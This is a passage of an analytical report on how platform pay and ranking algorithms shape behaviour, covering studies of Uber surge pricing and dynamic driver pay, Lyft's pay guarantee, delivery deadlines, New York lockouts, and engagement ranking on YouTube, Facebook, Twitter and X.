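Despite these problems, surge pricing appears to have a net benefit. Castillo (2025), in the published version of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber data to model what would happen if prices did not vary with supply and demand. Compared with that alternative, surge pricing is worth $3.57 to passengers for every $100 of fares, while it costs drivers 98 cents and lowers Uber's current profits by 50 cents. The total gain is about 2% of fares. Passengers at every income level benefit, while drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose the most.

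Castillo's 2020 draft explains why passengers gain and drivers lose from surge pricing. Surge pricing saves time for both, but passengers value the time more because they often use Uber when they are in a hurry. Drivers' time was worth only slightly more than the minimum wage, after driving costs. A surge also gives scarce cars to the passengers willing to pay the most, instead of those who happen to be near one. Drivers get no similar benefit, because they earn about the same from a trip whoever the passenger is.

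The remaining reason is that surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average. With a single price level, Uber would have to keep fares high at all hours to avoid wild goose chases at busy times, and drivers would benefit. Drivers' loss therefore depends partly on what Uber would charge without surge pricing. In the draft, Castillo assumed that Uber would choose the price level best for passengers. Castillo also suggested that Uber accepts lower current profits from surge pricing because satisfied passengers are more likely to come back.

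A study of two Chinese cities by Wei Miao and colleagues, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers*, also found that full-time drivers do worse. *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, by Miao's colleague Tang, reports that surge pricing led full-time drivers to work 2% fewer hours and earn 7.8% less a week, while part-time drivers worked 17% more hours and earned 21.3% more. As with Uber's fare increases, the extra hours some drivers worked left fewer passengers for the rest.

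The direction of Castillo's results is more certain than their size. The estimated gain to passengers was 6.97% of fares in the January 2020 draft, 5.25% in the October draft and 3.57% in the published version. Like the published version, the October draft found that drivers and Uber lose, but it estimated larger losses. All these figures compare the real market with a simulated one without surge pricing, since Castillo could not observe that market directly. The October draft used data from Houston when Uber was the only ride-hailing platform there, so it can't show how competition would change the result.

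Drivers in Castillo's model choose when to work and where to wait, but they don't log off together to raise the fare. A surge staged this way makes passengers pay more without relieving a real shortage. If drivers did this every evening, passengers would probably gain less from surge pricing than Castillo estimates, and the drivers who took part might not lose at all.

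## Ride-hailing evidence: pay offers that adjust to each trip and driver

Uber used to pay drivers in Britain for time and distance and keep a fixed commission, at first 20% of the fare and later 25%. When surge pricing raised a fare, drivers got at least £7.50 of every extra £10 that passengers paid. Uber replaced this system in 2023 and now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The driver sees only the pay. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after the change in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*.

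### From a rate to an offer

Uber made a similar change in the United States. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), the company said a driver's pay would depend on base fares, the trip's estimated length and duration, demand at the destination and surge pricing. Uber told drivers that the time needed to reach the passenger could also count, and that some short trips would pay slightly more and some long ones slightly less.

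These offers help drivers by showing them the pay and the drop-off point before they accept a trip. In 2017, Uber's Houston drivers had to accept trips without knowing the destination. But drivers can no longer check the pay against a known rate. In Britain, Uber bars them from asking passengers what they paid, and it began showing drivers its average share for the week only around the end of 2024. That share can vary widely from trip to trip. TaxiPoint reports that Uber's British terms allow a fee of between about 3% and nearly half of the fare.

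### How a platform could learn what drivers will accept

Each time a driver accepts or refuses an offer, the platform records what that driver will work for. Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a trip, and the platform has estimated how likely two drivers are to accept each of three possible offers. Driver A is choosy, and driver B needs money today.

| Offer to the driver | Platform keeps if the driver accepts | Chance that A accepts | Chance that B accepts | Platform's expected income from A | Platform's expected income from B | Average of the two |
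|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 40% | 90% | $4.00 | $9.00 | $6.50 |
| $12 | $8 | 80% | 95% | $6.40 | $7.60 | $7.00 |
| $14 | $6 | 95% | 100% | $5.70 | $6.00 | $5.85 |

A platform that knows how drivers respond in general, but can't tell A from B, earns the most by offering both $12. If it keeps a separate estimate for each driver, it will offer A $12 and B $10 for the same trip. Both systems learn from acceptances, but only the second pays B less because B was willing to take less. Unlike a free-fall contract, the second system doesn't depend on drivers misjudging anything.

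Accepting a job also doesn't always mean that a driver is content with the pay. In a workshop held by Binns and colleagues, one driver described taking jobs "whether it suits me or not" for fear that earlier refusals had stopped the offers. A system that treated such acceptances as a sign of good pay would set its offers too low.

Drivers who thought that accepting or refusing offers affected their future pay would have a reason to turn down low ones. A platform with other drivers waiting nearby loses little from one refusal, so refusing low offers would work better if many drivers did it together, as in the switch-offs at Reagan National Airport.

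### What happened to pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. It helped 258 British drivers use data-protection law to get their records from Uber, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared the years before and after Uber introduced the new system, which they call dynamic pricing. All hourly figures are before costs such as fuel.

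| Average, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers spent about 60% of their working time on a job in the year before the change and 53% in the year after. Roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay while on a job. An influx of drivers could lengthen waits under any pay formula, as it did after Uber's American fare increases. Drivers in the workshop blamed Uber's recruitment. Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers, because it doesn't pay them for waiting.

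Uber says its *take rate*, the share of the passenger's fare that it keeps, has stayed roughly flat. The study's data support this for the mean, which stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

An average of percentages can also stay the same while the platform keeps a larger share of the money. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average take rate is 25%, but it has kept £17 of £50, which is 34%. Something like this may have happened in Britain. Fares minus driver pay rose from £8.47 for each hour drivers spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The earlier period includes the worst of the pandemic, so it isn't an ideal baseline. Uber's weekly figures for its take rate differ from the researchers'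 because Uber subtracts passenger discounts and third-party charges.

Binns and colleagues found that Uber's share was highest where passengers paid the most per minute, and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips. Some of this is arithmetic, because once fares and pay vary separately, trips on which the platform keeps a large share tend to have unusually high fares or unusually low pay. Still, the pattern confirms that drivers no longer automatically earn more when passengers pay more.

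The effects also differed between drivers. Among the 114 who worked throughout the two years, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 (apparently not adjusted for inflation). Pay fell for 93 drivers and rose for 21. The researchers found no clear difference in hours or experience between those who gained and those who lost. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and diverged afterwards, but chance alone would produce some gap because the researchers had grouped drivers by whether their pay rose.

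They also tested whether drivers' experience had lost its value, by training models on one year's trips to predict pay in another. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay far worse than guessing the average would. But one trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023, so quirks in some years' records may partly explain the poor result for 2022. A model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024, which suggests drivers could learn the new pattern in time.

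The 258 volunteers are a small fraction of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers. They had signed up with a campaign group, which drivers with complaints are probably more likely to do. The study has no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from changes in demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own behaviour. Their evidence that Uber's share now varies from trip to trip is much stronger, because the old commission was fixed.

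### Three American drivers

An American analysis from June 2026 reports a much larger rise in the take rate. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, who had completed about 50,000 trips between them. Uber kept no more than 20% of each fare about a decade earlier, but more than 50% in some cities by 2026. Fares and driver pay began to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut pay, and the gap widened after upfront pricing arrived in 2022.

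The 50,000 trips give a precise picture of these three drivers but are very weak evidence about other American drivers, because trips by the same person share a city, a car and a set of working habits. All three drivers also used the same earnings app, which put them in touch with Sherman. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* (2026), each had worked in one city for at least five years and mostly did similar kinds of trip, which makes it easier to compare one year with the next for the same driver.

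Uber says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the disagreement over Uber's share is about insurance. Jalopnik describes a charge for commercial insurance and operating expenses that accounted for nearly 20% of the cost of a ride. Suppose a passenger pays $20, of which $10 goes to the driver and $4 to this charge. Uber's share is 50% if the charge counts as Uber's income and 30% if it doesn't. Uber says its American take rate is around 20% after subtracting insurance. But it also says the charge on a given trip is not specifically tied to the cost of insuring that trip, so outsiders can't tell how much of the charge pays for insurance.

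A larger set of records gives a figure between the two. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), an analysis by a drivers' union, used tax data on more than 1.4 million trips from 2019 to 2024. The average amount Uber took per trip rose from $4.69 to $13.06, and its average share reached 35%. The union has an interest in a high number, as Uber does in a low one. Seattle's fares are also unusually high.

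Researchers could not tell from even a reliable take rate whether Uber pays drivers differently based on their past behaviour, because a platform could double its share by raising fares while paying every driver the same.

### The claim that pay is personal

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International took that question to court, filing a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, including Britain (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*). The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* puts the number of drivers at about 241,000.

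The claim relies on the GDPR, the European data-protection law that restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The claimants allege that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make such decisions unlawfully. They also allege that Uber unlawfully used drivers' data to train AI models and transferred data outside the EU without adequate safeguards.

Oxera, an economics consultancy the claimant commissioned to estimate the losses, found that dynamic pay had cost affected British drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, and affected Dutch drivers €7,500 a year since 2022. The British estimate starts two years before the change that Binns and colleagues studied, so the two results don't measure the same thing. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a litigation funder could receive up to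 25% of drivers' compensation if the claim succeeds.

Uber rejects the allegations. It says it doesn't adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use drivers' records of accepting and refusing trips to personalise pay. It says it calculates pay from information about the trip, such as duration and destination, so it can pay more for unattractive trips.

None of the evidence from Britain, the United States or the Amsterdam filing shows that Uber tailors pay to an individual driver's acceptance history, which remains an allegation. Drivers say Uber has offered them different rates for the same job, but pay also depends on the distance to the passenger, and two drivers are rarely in exactly the same place. They also say Uber offers less for a return journey after a long trip because it calculates that they won't want to drive home empty. A system could set that lower offer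 using only the driver's location, or how drivers in general respond to such trips.

Sharp, of Britain's Trades Union Congress, collects 11 workers' accounts in *The human price of dynamic pay* and warns that platforms "may" offer different workers different rates for the same job. Researchers can use accounts like these to decide what to test, but not to rule out other explanations.

The most suggestive statement comes from Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. On a call with investors about the company's results for late 2023, he said Uber had moved to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". He also described targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. This could mean setting a personal price or choosing which driver sees a trip first. Choosing who sees a trip first would still affect what drivers earn, and Uber's denial about pay offers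 doesn't cover it.

The British records don't settle the matter either. Drivers whose pay held up had slightly higher acceptance rates, the opposite of what the example of drivers A and B would lead us to expect. But drivers who get better offers will naturally accept more of them. The model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024 pay, leaving 11% for everything else, including any personal adjustment. That is still enough to matter, because if pay typically differed from the average trip's by £10, the unexplained part would typically be about £3.30.

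Researchers could test the allegation by placing drivers with different acceptance histories side by side and comparing their offers for identical trips. They would need to repeat the comparison many times so that small differences in timing average out. Consumer Reports found a median gap of 42.4% between the highest and lowest prices passengers saw on 30 routes, and Uber attributed such gaps to continuously changing conditions. Uber could answer the question more directly by disclosing which inputs its pay system uses.

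In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated in the case, explains that these decisions were account deactivations for suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber said it would appeal. The fine doesn't establish whether Uber's pay system uses drivers' acceptance histories, and the Amsterdam court could find that system unlawful without settling the question.

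### Lyft's guarantee

Lyft's guarantee of February 2024 let pay vary from trip to trip but limited the company's share over the week. If a driver's passengers pay $1,000 in a week after taxes and other external charges, and the driver has earned $660, Lyft adds $40 to bring the driver's pay to 70%. Lyft introduced the scheme in its major markets three months before the rest of the country. This let Li and colleagues compare drivers who had joined with drivers who had not, using records of about 47 million rides.

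Li and colleagues estimate that drivers worked longer hours and also earned more per hour, by as much as 81% in one comparison. Utilisation, measured here as the share of time from accepting a trip to drop-off that drivers had a passenger in the car, rose by about 4 to 12 percentage points. Passengers opened the app about 3% more often in the places with the guarantee, and Lyft's hourly revenue from these drivers also rose.

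The gains in earnings and utilisation are probably smaller than they look. The data leave out waiting time, and they also seem to include weeks when a driver did no work, with both measures entered as zero. Such weeks make up more than half of the records. If drivers worked in more weeks, both averages would then rise even if nothing changed while they were driving.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of showing drivers how Lyft split each fare. Drivers who had always received more than 70% before the change increased their hours by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for the others. The first group had little to gain from the guarantee, so the researchers conclude that transparency had an effect of its own. But a guarantee can reassure even drivers who never need it, so it may have contributed to this group's increase. Hours rose most among drivers whose hourly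 earnings had been steady, which fits this explanation if, as the researchers assume, those drivers had chosen steady earnings because they dislike risk. The researchers found no clear effect among drivers with the most variable earnings.

Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from Uber. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for other platforms responded more strongly, so Lyft might have gained less if its competitors had offered the same terms. The guarantee protects only the drivers' share of the fare, so if Lyft lowered its fares, drivers could receive 70% and still earn less.

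### Delivery deadlines in China and lockouts in New York

Delivery platforms in China created a similar loop with deadlines. The Chinese magazine *Renwu* reported in September 2020 that riders who faced fines for lateness ran red lights and rode against the traffic. The platforms used their faster times to predict how long deliveries should take, and the deadlines became shorter. A former station manager for Meituan, one of the two largest platforms, recalled that the limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 38 in 2018. *Renwu*'s interviews can't show how much of the reduction came from traffic violations and how much from better routes. After the article, Meituan promised riders eight minutes of leeway, and its rival Ele.me let customers offer them extra time. In 2021 Chinese regulators told platforms not to base their targets on an algorithm's strictest results,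 and in 2025 Meituan said it would phase out fines for late deliveries.

In New York City, the platforms were the ones to game a formula. Since 2019 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission has set a minimum payment for each trip, at first

minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' time on the app that they spend with a passenger. Dividing by it compensates drivers for waiting. At the initial rate of 58%, platforms had to pay at least $23.00 for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles. At 64%, the minimum would be $20.85. Platforms could therefore lower their future costs by keeping idle drivers off the app, and both Uber and Lyft locked drivers out at quiet times, first in 2019 and again in 2024. Lockouts can shorten the wait for drivers who are still online. But a driver who sits in a parked car until the app lets them back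 in is still waiting for work, and that time no longer counts in the formula. In 2025 the commission raised the minimum rates and restricted lockouts.

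## Content-platform evidence: what creators make when rankings and payouts change

Ride-hailing platforms pay drivers for each trip, but content platforms reward creators mainly with attention, which creators can sell to sponsors. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a forecast that American social-media creators will get 59% of their 2026 income from sponsored content and 24% from platform payouts. Ranking algorithms allocate the attention, so they create incentives even on a platform that pays creators nothing.

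Most large platforms rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicks, comments and time spent watching. Engagement is a proxy for what viewers value. Careful research and a misleading headline can both raise it, so the ranking can reward improvement and gaming in a single post.

### Clickbait and quality

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can add quality and clickbait to a post. Both raise engagement, but viewers like quality and dislike clickbait, which is easier to produce. The platform recommends the most engaging post that the viewer would still prefer to doing something else.

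Suppose that

viewer's benefit = 1 + quality − clickbait

engagement = quality + clickbait

A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator, and a unit of quality costs 1. If a creator spends 0.5 on a post, the most engaging post that viewers will accept depends on the cost of clickbait.

| Cost of a unit of clickbait | Clickbait | Quality | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
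| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The creator adds clickbait until viewers are about to leave, and then has to add quality to make room for more clickbait, so the two rise together. Making clickbait harder to produce lowers quality, because the creator has less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues proved that this drop in quality occurs on average whenever all viewers are equally tolerant of clickbait. They suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

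Viewers gain nothing in any row of the table. If the platform recommended posts at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or clickbait, and each viewer would get 1 unit of benefit from a plain post. With two kinds of viewer, engagement ranking can leave viewers better or worse off than random recommendations.

Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen only when creators change what they post, because engagement ranking picks the most engaging posts from any fixed set. When viewers differ widely in their tolerance, each creator aims at one narrow group, and an audience that small doesn't justify spending much on quality. Platforms usually can't observe quality directly, but they could estimate it by surveying users.

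Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between clickbait and quality in survey data on tweets, measuring clickbait by the author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Readers may like a tweet because it is angry, so the correlation could arise even if angry authors put no more work into their tweets than anyone else.

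### Why effort can fall as the platform learns

A platform also learns from experience which creators to recommend. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, proved that two standard learning algorithms can drive creators' effort towards zero. In their model, creators choose how much effort to put into each round's content, and the platform finds out how good the content was only after recommending it. For the simpler algorithm, a slightly loosened version of their bound is

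effort ≤ [*η* × *β* / (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*c* − 1))

The learning rate, *η*, measures how strongly one round's results affect later recommendations. Creators value the next round *β* times as much as this one, and their cost of effort is effort raised to the power *c*.

Learning algorithms of this kind usually reduce *η* over time, roughly in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* rounds. If *η* is exactly 1/√*t*, *β* is 0.9 and *c* is 2, effort cannot exceed 9/√*t*. The limit is 0.9 in round 100 and 0.09 in round 10,000. By then the platform has such a long record of each creator that one good video hardly changes it, but making a good video still takes as much work as before.

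Creators take advantage of a platform algorithm that gives old rounds as much weight as new ones, just as the employer in the free-fall contract took advantage of a worker who did the same. The algorithm still has no regret, because regret doesn't count the better videos that creators would have made under a different algorithm.

Hu and colleagues designed an algorithm that permanently stops recommending anyone whose content falls below a set standard. If ten creators share the recommendations equally, staying eligible for the next round is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to each of them. An effort of 0.3 reduces a creator's utility by 0.3² = 0.09, so a standard just under 0.3 will keep all ten working until the last round, when they have no future recommendations to lose.

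With 100 creators, the standard would have to drop below 0.095, because each creator would get fewer recommendations. Another of the paper's algorithms avoids this by giving each creator a separate standard and audience. In the extreme case, promising every viewer to one creator would make an effort of almost 0.95 worthwhile for that creator. When viewers' tastes differ enough, dividing them among specialists works better.

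These proofs assume that the platform learns the quality of everything creators make, including content it didn't recommend. A real platform would probably have to apply its standard to a proxy such as engagement. It could then permanently exclude a good creator over one misjudged video, or keep a poor one who is good at clickbait.

### More advertising and more variety on YouTube

Changes in incentives can also lead creators to make more varied work. YouTube used to allow one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, studied the effect using data on over 15,000 German channels and more than a million videos. The option of extra breaks made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to produce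 mainstream content.

Kerkhof (2021), an earlier draft of the paper, describes the method in detail. A video counted as mainstream if at least one of its keywords was in the top 1% by views in its category that month. About 45% of videos met this definition. Kerkhof treated a channel as having gained the option if it started making noticeably more videos between ten and fourteen minutes long.

A simple comparison showed almost no difference between these channels and the rest. But creators had chosen whether to lengthen their videos, and those who cared most about money might also have been most drawn to popular topics. Kerkhof therefore used the typical length of a channel's videos before the change. A creator who made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes more easily than one who made three-minute videos, and neither had chosen that length with the rule in mind.

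Each extra minute of typical length made a channel 2.9 percentage points more likely to gain the option and its videos 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. If length affected the choice of topic only through the extra breaks, the effect of gaining the option is

−0.6 / 2.9 ≈ −0.2, or about 20 percentage points

The assumption is plausible. Before November 2015, channels with longer and shorter videos showed no clear difference in trend. Kerkhof also found little effect among channels without advertising, whose owners had nothing to gain from extra ad breaks. The effect was also close to zero for channels with fewer than 1,000 subscribers, probably because they would have earned too little to justify changing topic.

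Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers respond to advertising as they would to a price in money. Someone watching a video on a popular topic can easily switch to a similar channel with fewer interruptions, but a niche channel has fewer close substitutes. Channels that gained the option also drew comments from a smaller circle of people, which is consistent with this explanation. An earlier study by Sun and Zhu found the opposite on a Chinese platform, where sharing advertising revenue pushed bloggers towards popular topics. Those advertisements weren't intrusive, so the bloggers had less reason to fear that they would drive readers away.

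The creators uploaded about two more videos a month and made only slightly fewer mainstream ones, so most of the change came from additional niche videos.

It isn't clear that viewers were better off. The share of positive ratings fell by about 4 percentage points from 91%, but viewers may have been objecting to the advertising rather than the videos. Views per video rose, but YouTube may have recommended videos with more ad breaks because it also earns money from advertising. Kerkhof did not measure whether the extra variety was worth the extra interruptions. The ten-minute threshold was a fixed rule that no AI system had chosen, so the study is evidence about how creators respond to pay, not about which rules an optimiser would learn to set.

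### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz use company documents to describe the internal scoring system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with further adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, a post with 20 likes and 20 significant comments would score 620 points, even if the comments were all part of an argument, compared with 200 points for a post with 200 likes.

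Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had changed their posts in response. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One BuzzFeed post about race had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising the publisher or arguing with each other, while BuzzFeed struggled to reach readers with its articles on self-care and animals.

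This testimony comes from people who were adapting to the algorithm, so it is good evidence of what they thought the algorithm rewarded. A party has little obvious reason to make up a story about its own campaigning getting nastier. But blaming Facebook is more flattering than admitting to a free choice, and the parties and publishers wanted the company to change the algorithm again. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. The 80% estimate came from the party's own team, and the researchers' report didn't compare the party with similar parties that the change hadn't affected.

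Other events could also have made posts more negative. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its algorithm.

The feed could also have become angrier without anyone writing differently. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that the 2018 change filtered out a large amount of non-political content from Pages, the accounts that publishers and organisations use. Political posts probably survived because they start discussions. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) describes data from the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on divisive topics had risen in the feed. That rise could reflect the algorithm's selection, a change in what publishers produced,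 or both.

To separate the two, researchers would need to examine everything parties posted, popular or not. A study of local American parties came closer by counting posts as well as shares. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, local Republican parties' posts got twice as many shares in total as local Democratic parties' posts in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought the algorithm might be responsible but found it hard to be sure, partly because the shift in shares came towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook announced the change.

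Facebook defended the change in a memo written before the press reports appeared. The company said research had linked meaningful engagement with friends and family to people's wellbeing, and accepted that users were more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views. This defence is about the posts people saw, not the parties' complaint about the posts they felt they had to write.

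Facebook's own measures also gave conflicting results. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed a decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Staff later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. In early tests, a similar change for civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it in 2020. According to a staff memo, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend it more widely if that meant a significant loss of interactions.

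### Experiments that change whose work people see

A platform can measure some of these responses by giving randomly chosen users a different ranking. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes such an experiment on one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms. The researchers stopped recommending some highly popular creators to one group of users. Those users spent 1.34% less time watching videos but uploaded 2.71% more of their own.

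The upload figure measures how viewers' own output changed when they saw less popular creators' work. Perhaps the viewers had more time to make videos, or felt more able to compete with what they saw. The figure doesn't measure how the creators whose work was withheld responded. They still had the rest of the platform's audience, so they had little reason to change. If the platform stopped recommending their work to anyone, they might make fewer videos or leave, while the creators who took their place might make more.

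Evidence suggests that creators do respond to exposure. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of another leading video service in which creators who got extra exposure made considerably more videos of no lower quality. Yao and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, also report that sending more Instagram traffic to popular creators often reduces activity among less prominent ones. They give no figures because a confidentiality agreement covers the details.

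Their model explains why better recommendations could reduce uploads. Suppose two creators compete for viewers who prefer the first one's videos. The viewers' attention is worth 100 units in total, and each video costs 1 unit to make. If the platform gives every video the same exposure, each creator does best by making 25 videos. If it favours the first creator's videos so strongly that they would get 90% of the views when both upload equally often, each creator makes only 9. An extra video by the first creator would mostly take views from that creator's other videos, and hardly anyone would see an extra video by the second.

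Viewers get a better match but have less to choose from. Chen and colleagues proved that a platform maximising its advertising revenue may therefore reward creators by showing viewers some videos they would rather not see. In their model, the platform can also pay the most able creators. It relies more on payment when each advertising view earns more, and viewers then see fewer unwanted recommendations.

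### Engagement and what users say they want

Engagement ranking can also show people posts they say they don't want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 American Twitter users about the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers mixed the two sets so that participants judged each tweet without knowing which set it came from.

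The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 would place the average tweet in one set above about 69% of the tweets in the other.

| Participants' judgement | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Author is angry | +0.47 |
| Author is angry (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
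| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Participant wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Participant wants to see tweets like it (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform, so a test that measured only time spent would have missed this dissatisfaction.

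Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each participant's tweets by how much the participant wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost all the hostility that disappeared was aimed at the participant's own side. A creator could still do well in such a ranking by attacking the other side's politicians, as long as mostly sympathetic readers saw the posts. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, half of them selected by Twitter's algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets might find more civil ones that people wanted to see. Users might also answer differently if they knew their answers determined their feed, just as people gave more likes when told that a music player counted them.

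The audit compared selections from tweets that people had already written, so it did not measure how the algorithm had changed what they wrote. If people had learned to write angrier tweets because the algorithm promoted them, the chronological feed would have become angrier too, and the gap between the two feeds would understate the algorithm's full effect.

### Paying for attention on X

In July 2023 X (formerly Twitter) launched Creator Revenue Sharing, which paid users according to how often people saw their posts. This added money to the attention that X's ranking already provided. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains*, interviewed the man behind Murray Hill Guy, an account known for provocative posts about dating. He had earned a little under $80,000 from X in about two years, working two to three hours a day. He admitted making up a story to go with a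 stranger's photograph, and said of hostile replies that "any engagement is good".

In 2026 X said it had hidden its 30 best-paid accounts from 3% of users, and that those users spent more time on the platform and used it on more days. X had therefore been paying the most to people whose posts, by its own measures, reduced use of the platform.

If X chose the 3% at random, the test is good evidence of how hiding those accounts affects the people who would have seen them. It doesn't isolate the effect of paying the accounts. They may have earned so much because X's ranking already showed their posts to so many people, and their owners might have posted the same things without pay. To find out whether paid accounts were especially bad for users, X could have hidden 30 equally prominent unpaid accounts from another group of users.

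The test also barely changed creators' incentives, since 97% of users could still see the accounts. It therefore can't show what those 30 people, or the many others who copied their methods, would post if the money stopped. A complete ban might have had a larger effect, because users in the test group could presumably still see other people's replies to the hidden accounts and imitations of their posts.

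On the video platform that Chan describes, hiding popular creators reduced watching time, so removing prominent accounts doesn't always increase use. The opposite result on X suggests that its ranking wasn't maximising time spent or daily use, even with the posts that already existed. The ranking may have given too much weight to immediate reactions such as replies. Immorlica and colleagues attribute disappointing engagement to creators aiming at narrow groups and investing less in quality. That can't explain the result on X, because the test changed what people saw before creators had any reason to respond.

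X then tried to remove people who were gaming the payments. In April 2026, it had announced a system to identify who first published a post and penalise accounts that copied it. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said X would remove anyone from the programme who asked for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replied. X would also consider suspending their accounts. It used its AI system, Grok, to find these users. Bier said that X had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in the latest payment cycle and would credit views of edited copies to the original uploader.

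These rules target particular methods of gaming, so each new rule gives people a reason to look for a method it doesn't cover. For example, someone who stops asking for replies can still get them by writing original insults, which don't break the rules against soliciting replies or stealing posts.

In August X announced that it would replace the whole programme, which it described as "misaligned" (Moon, 2026, *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program*). The old payments ended on 7 September. The new scheme, Original Content Rewards, pays for unique views by paying subscribers on the Home timeline. To join, an account needs at least 500 verified followers and 500,000 such views in the previous 90 days. The rules exclude copied posts, requests for engagement and anything potentially harmful.

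Because the new scheme counts unique views, a creator earns nothing extra when the same subscriber returns to a post to argue. But the scheme still pays for attention, and X approved Murray Hill Guy on the first day. Comparing posts from before and after 7 September would not isolate the effect of the new payments, because X also changed its enforcement and detection of copied posts during the year. X could learn more by randomly assigning creators to the old or new scheme for several months and comparing everything they posted, including posts few people saw.

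### AI-generated music on Deezer

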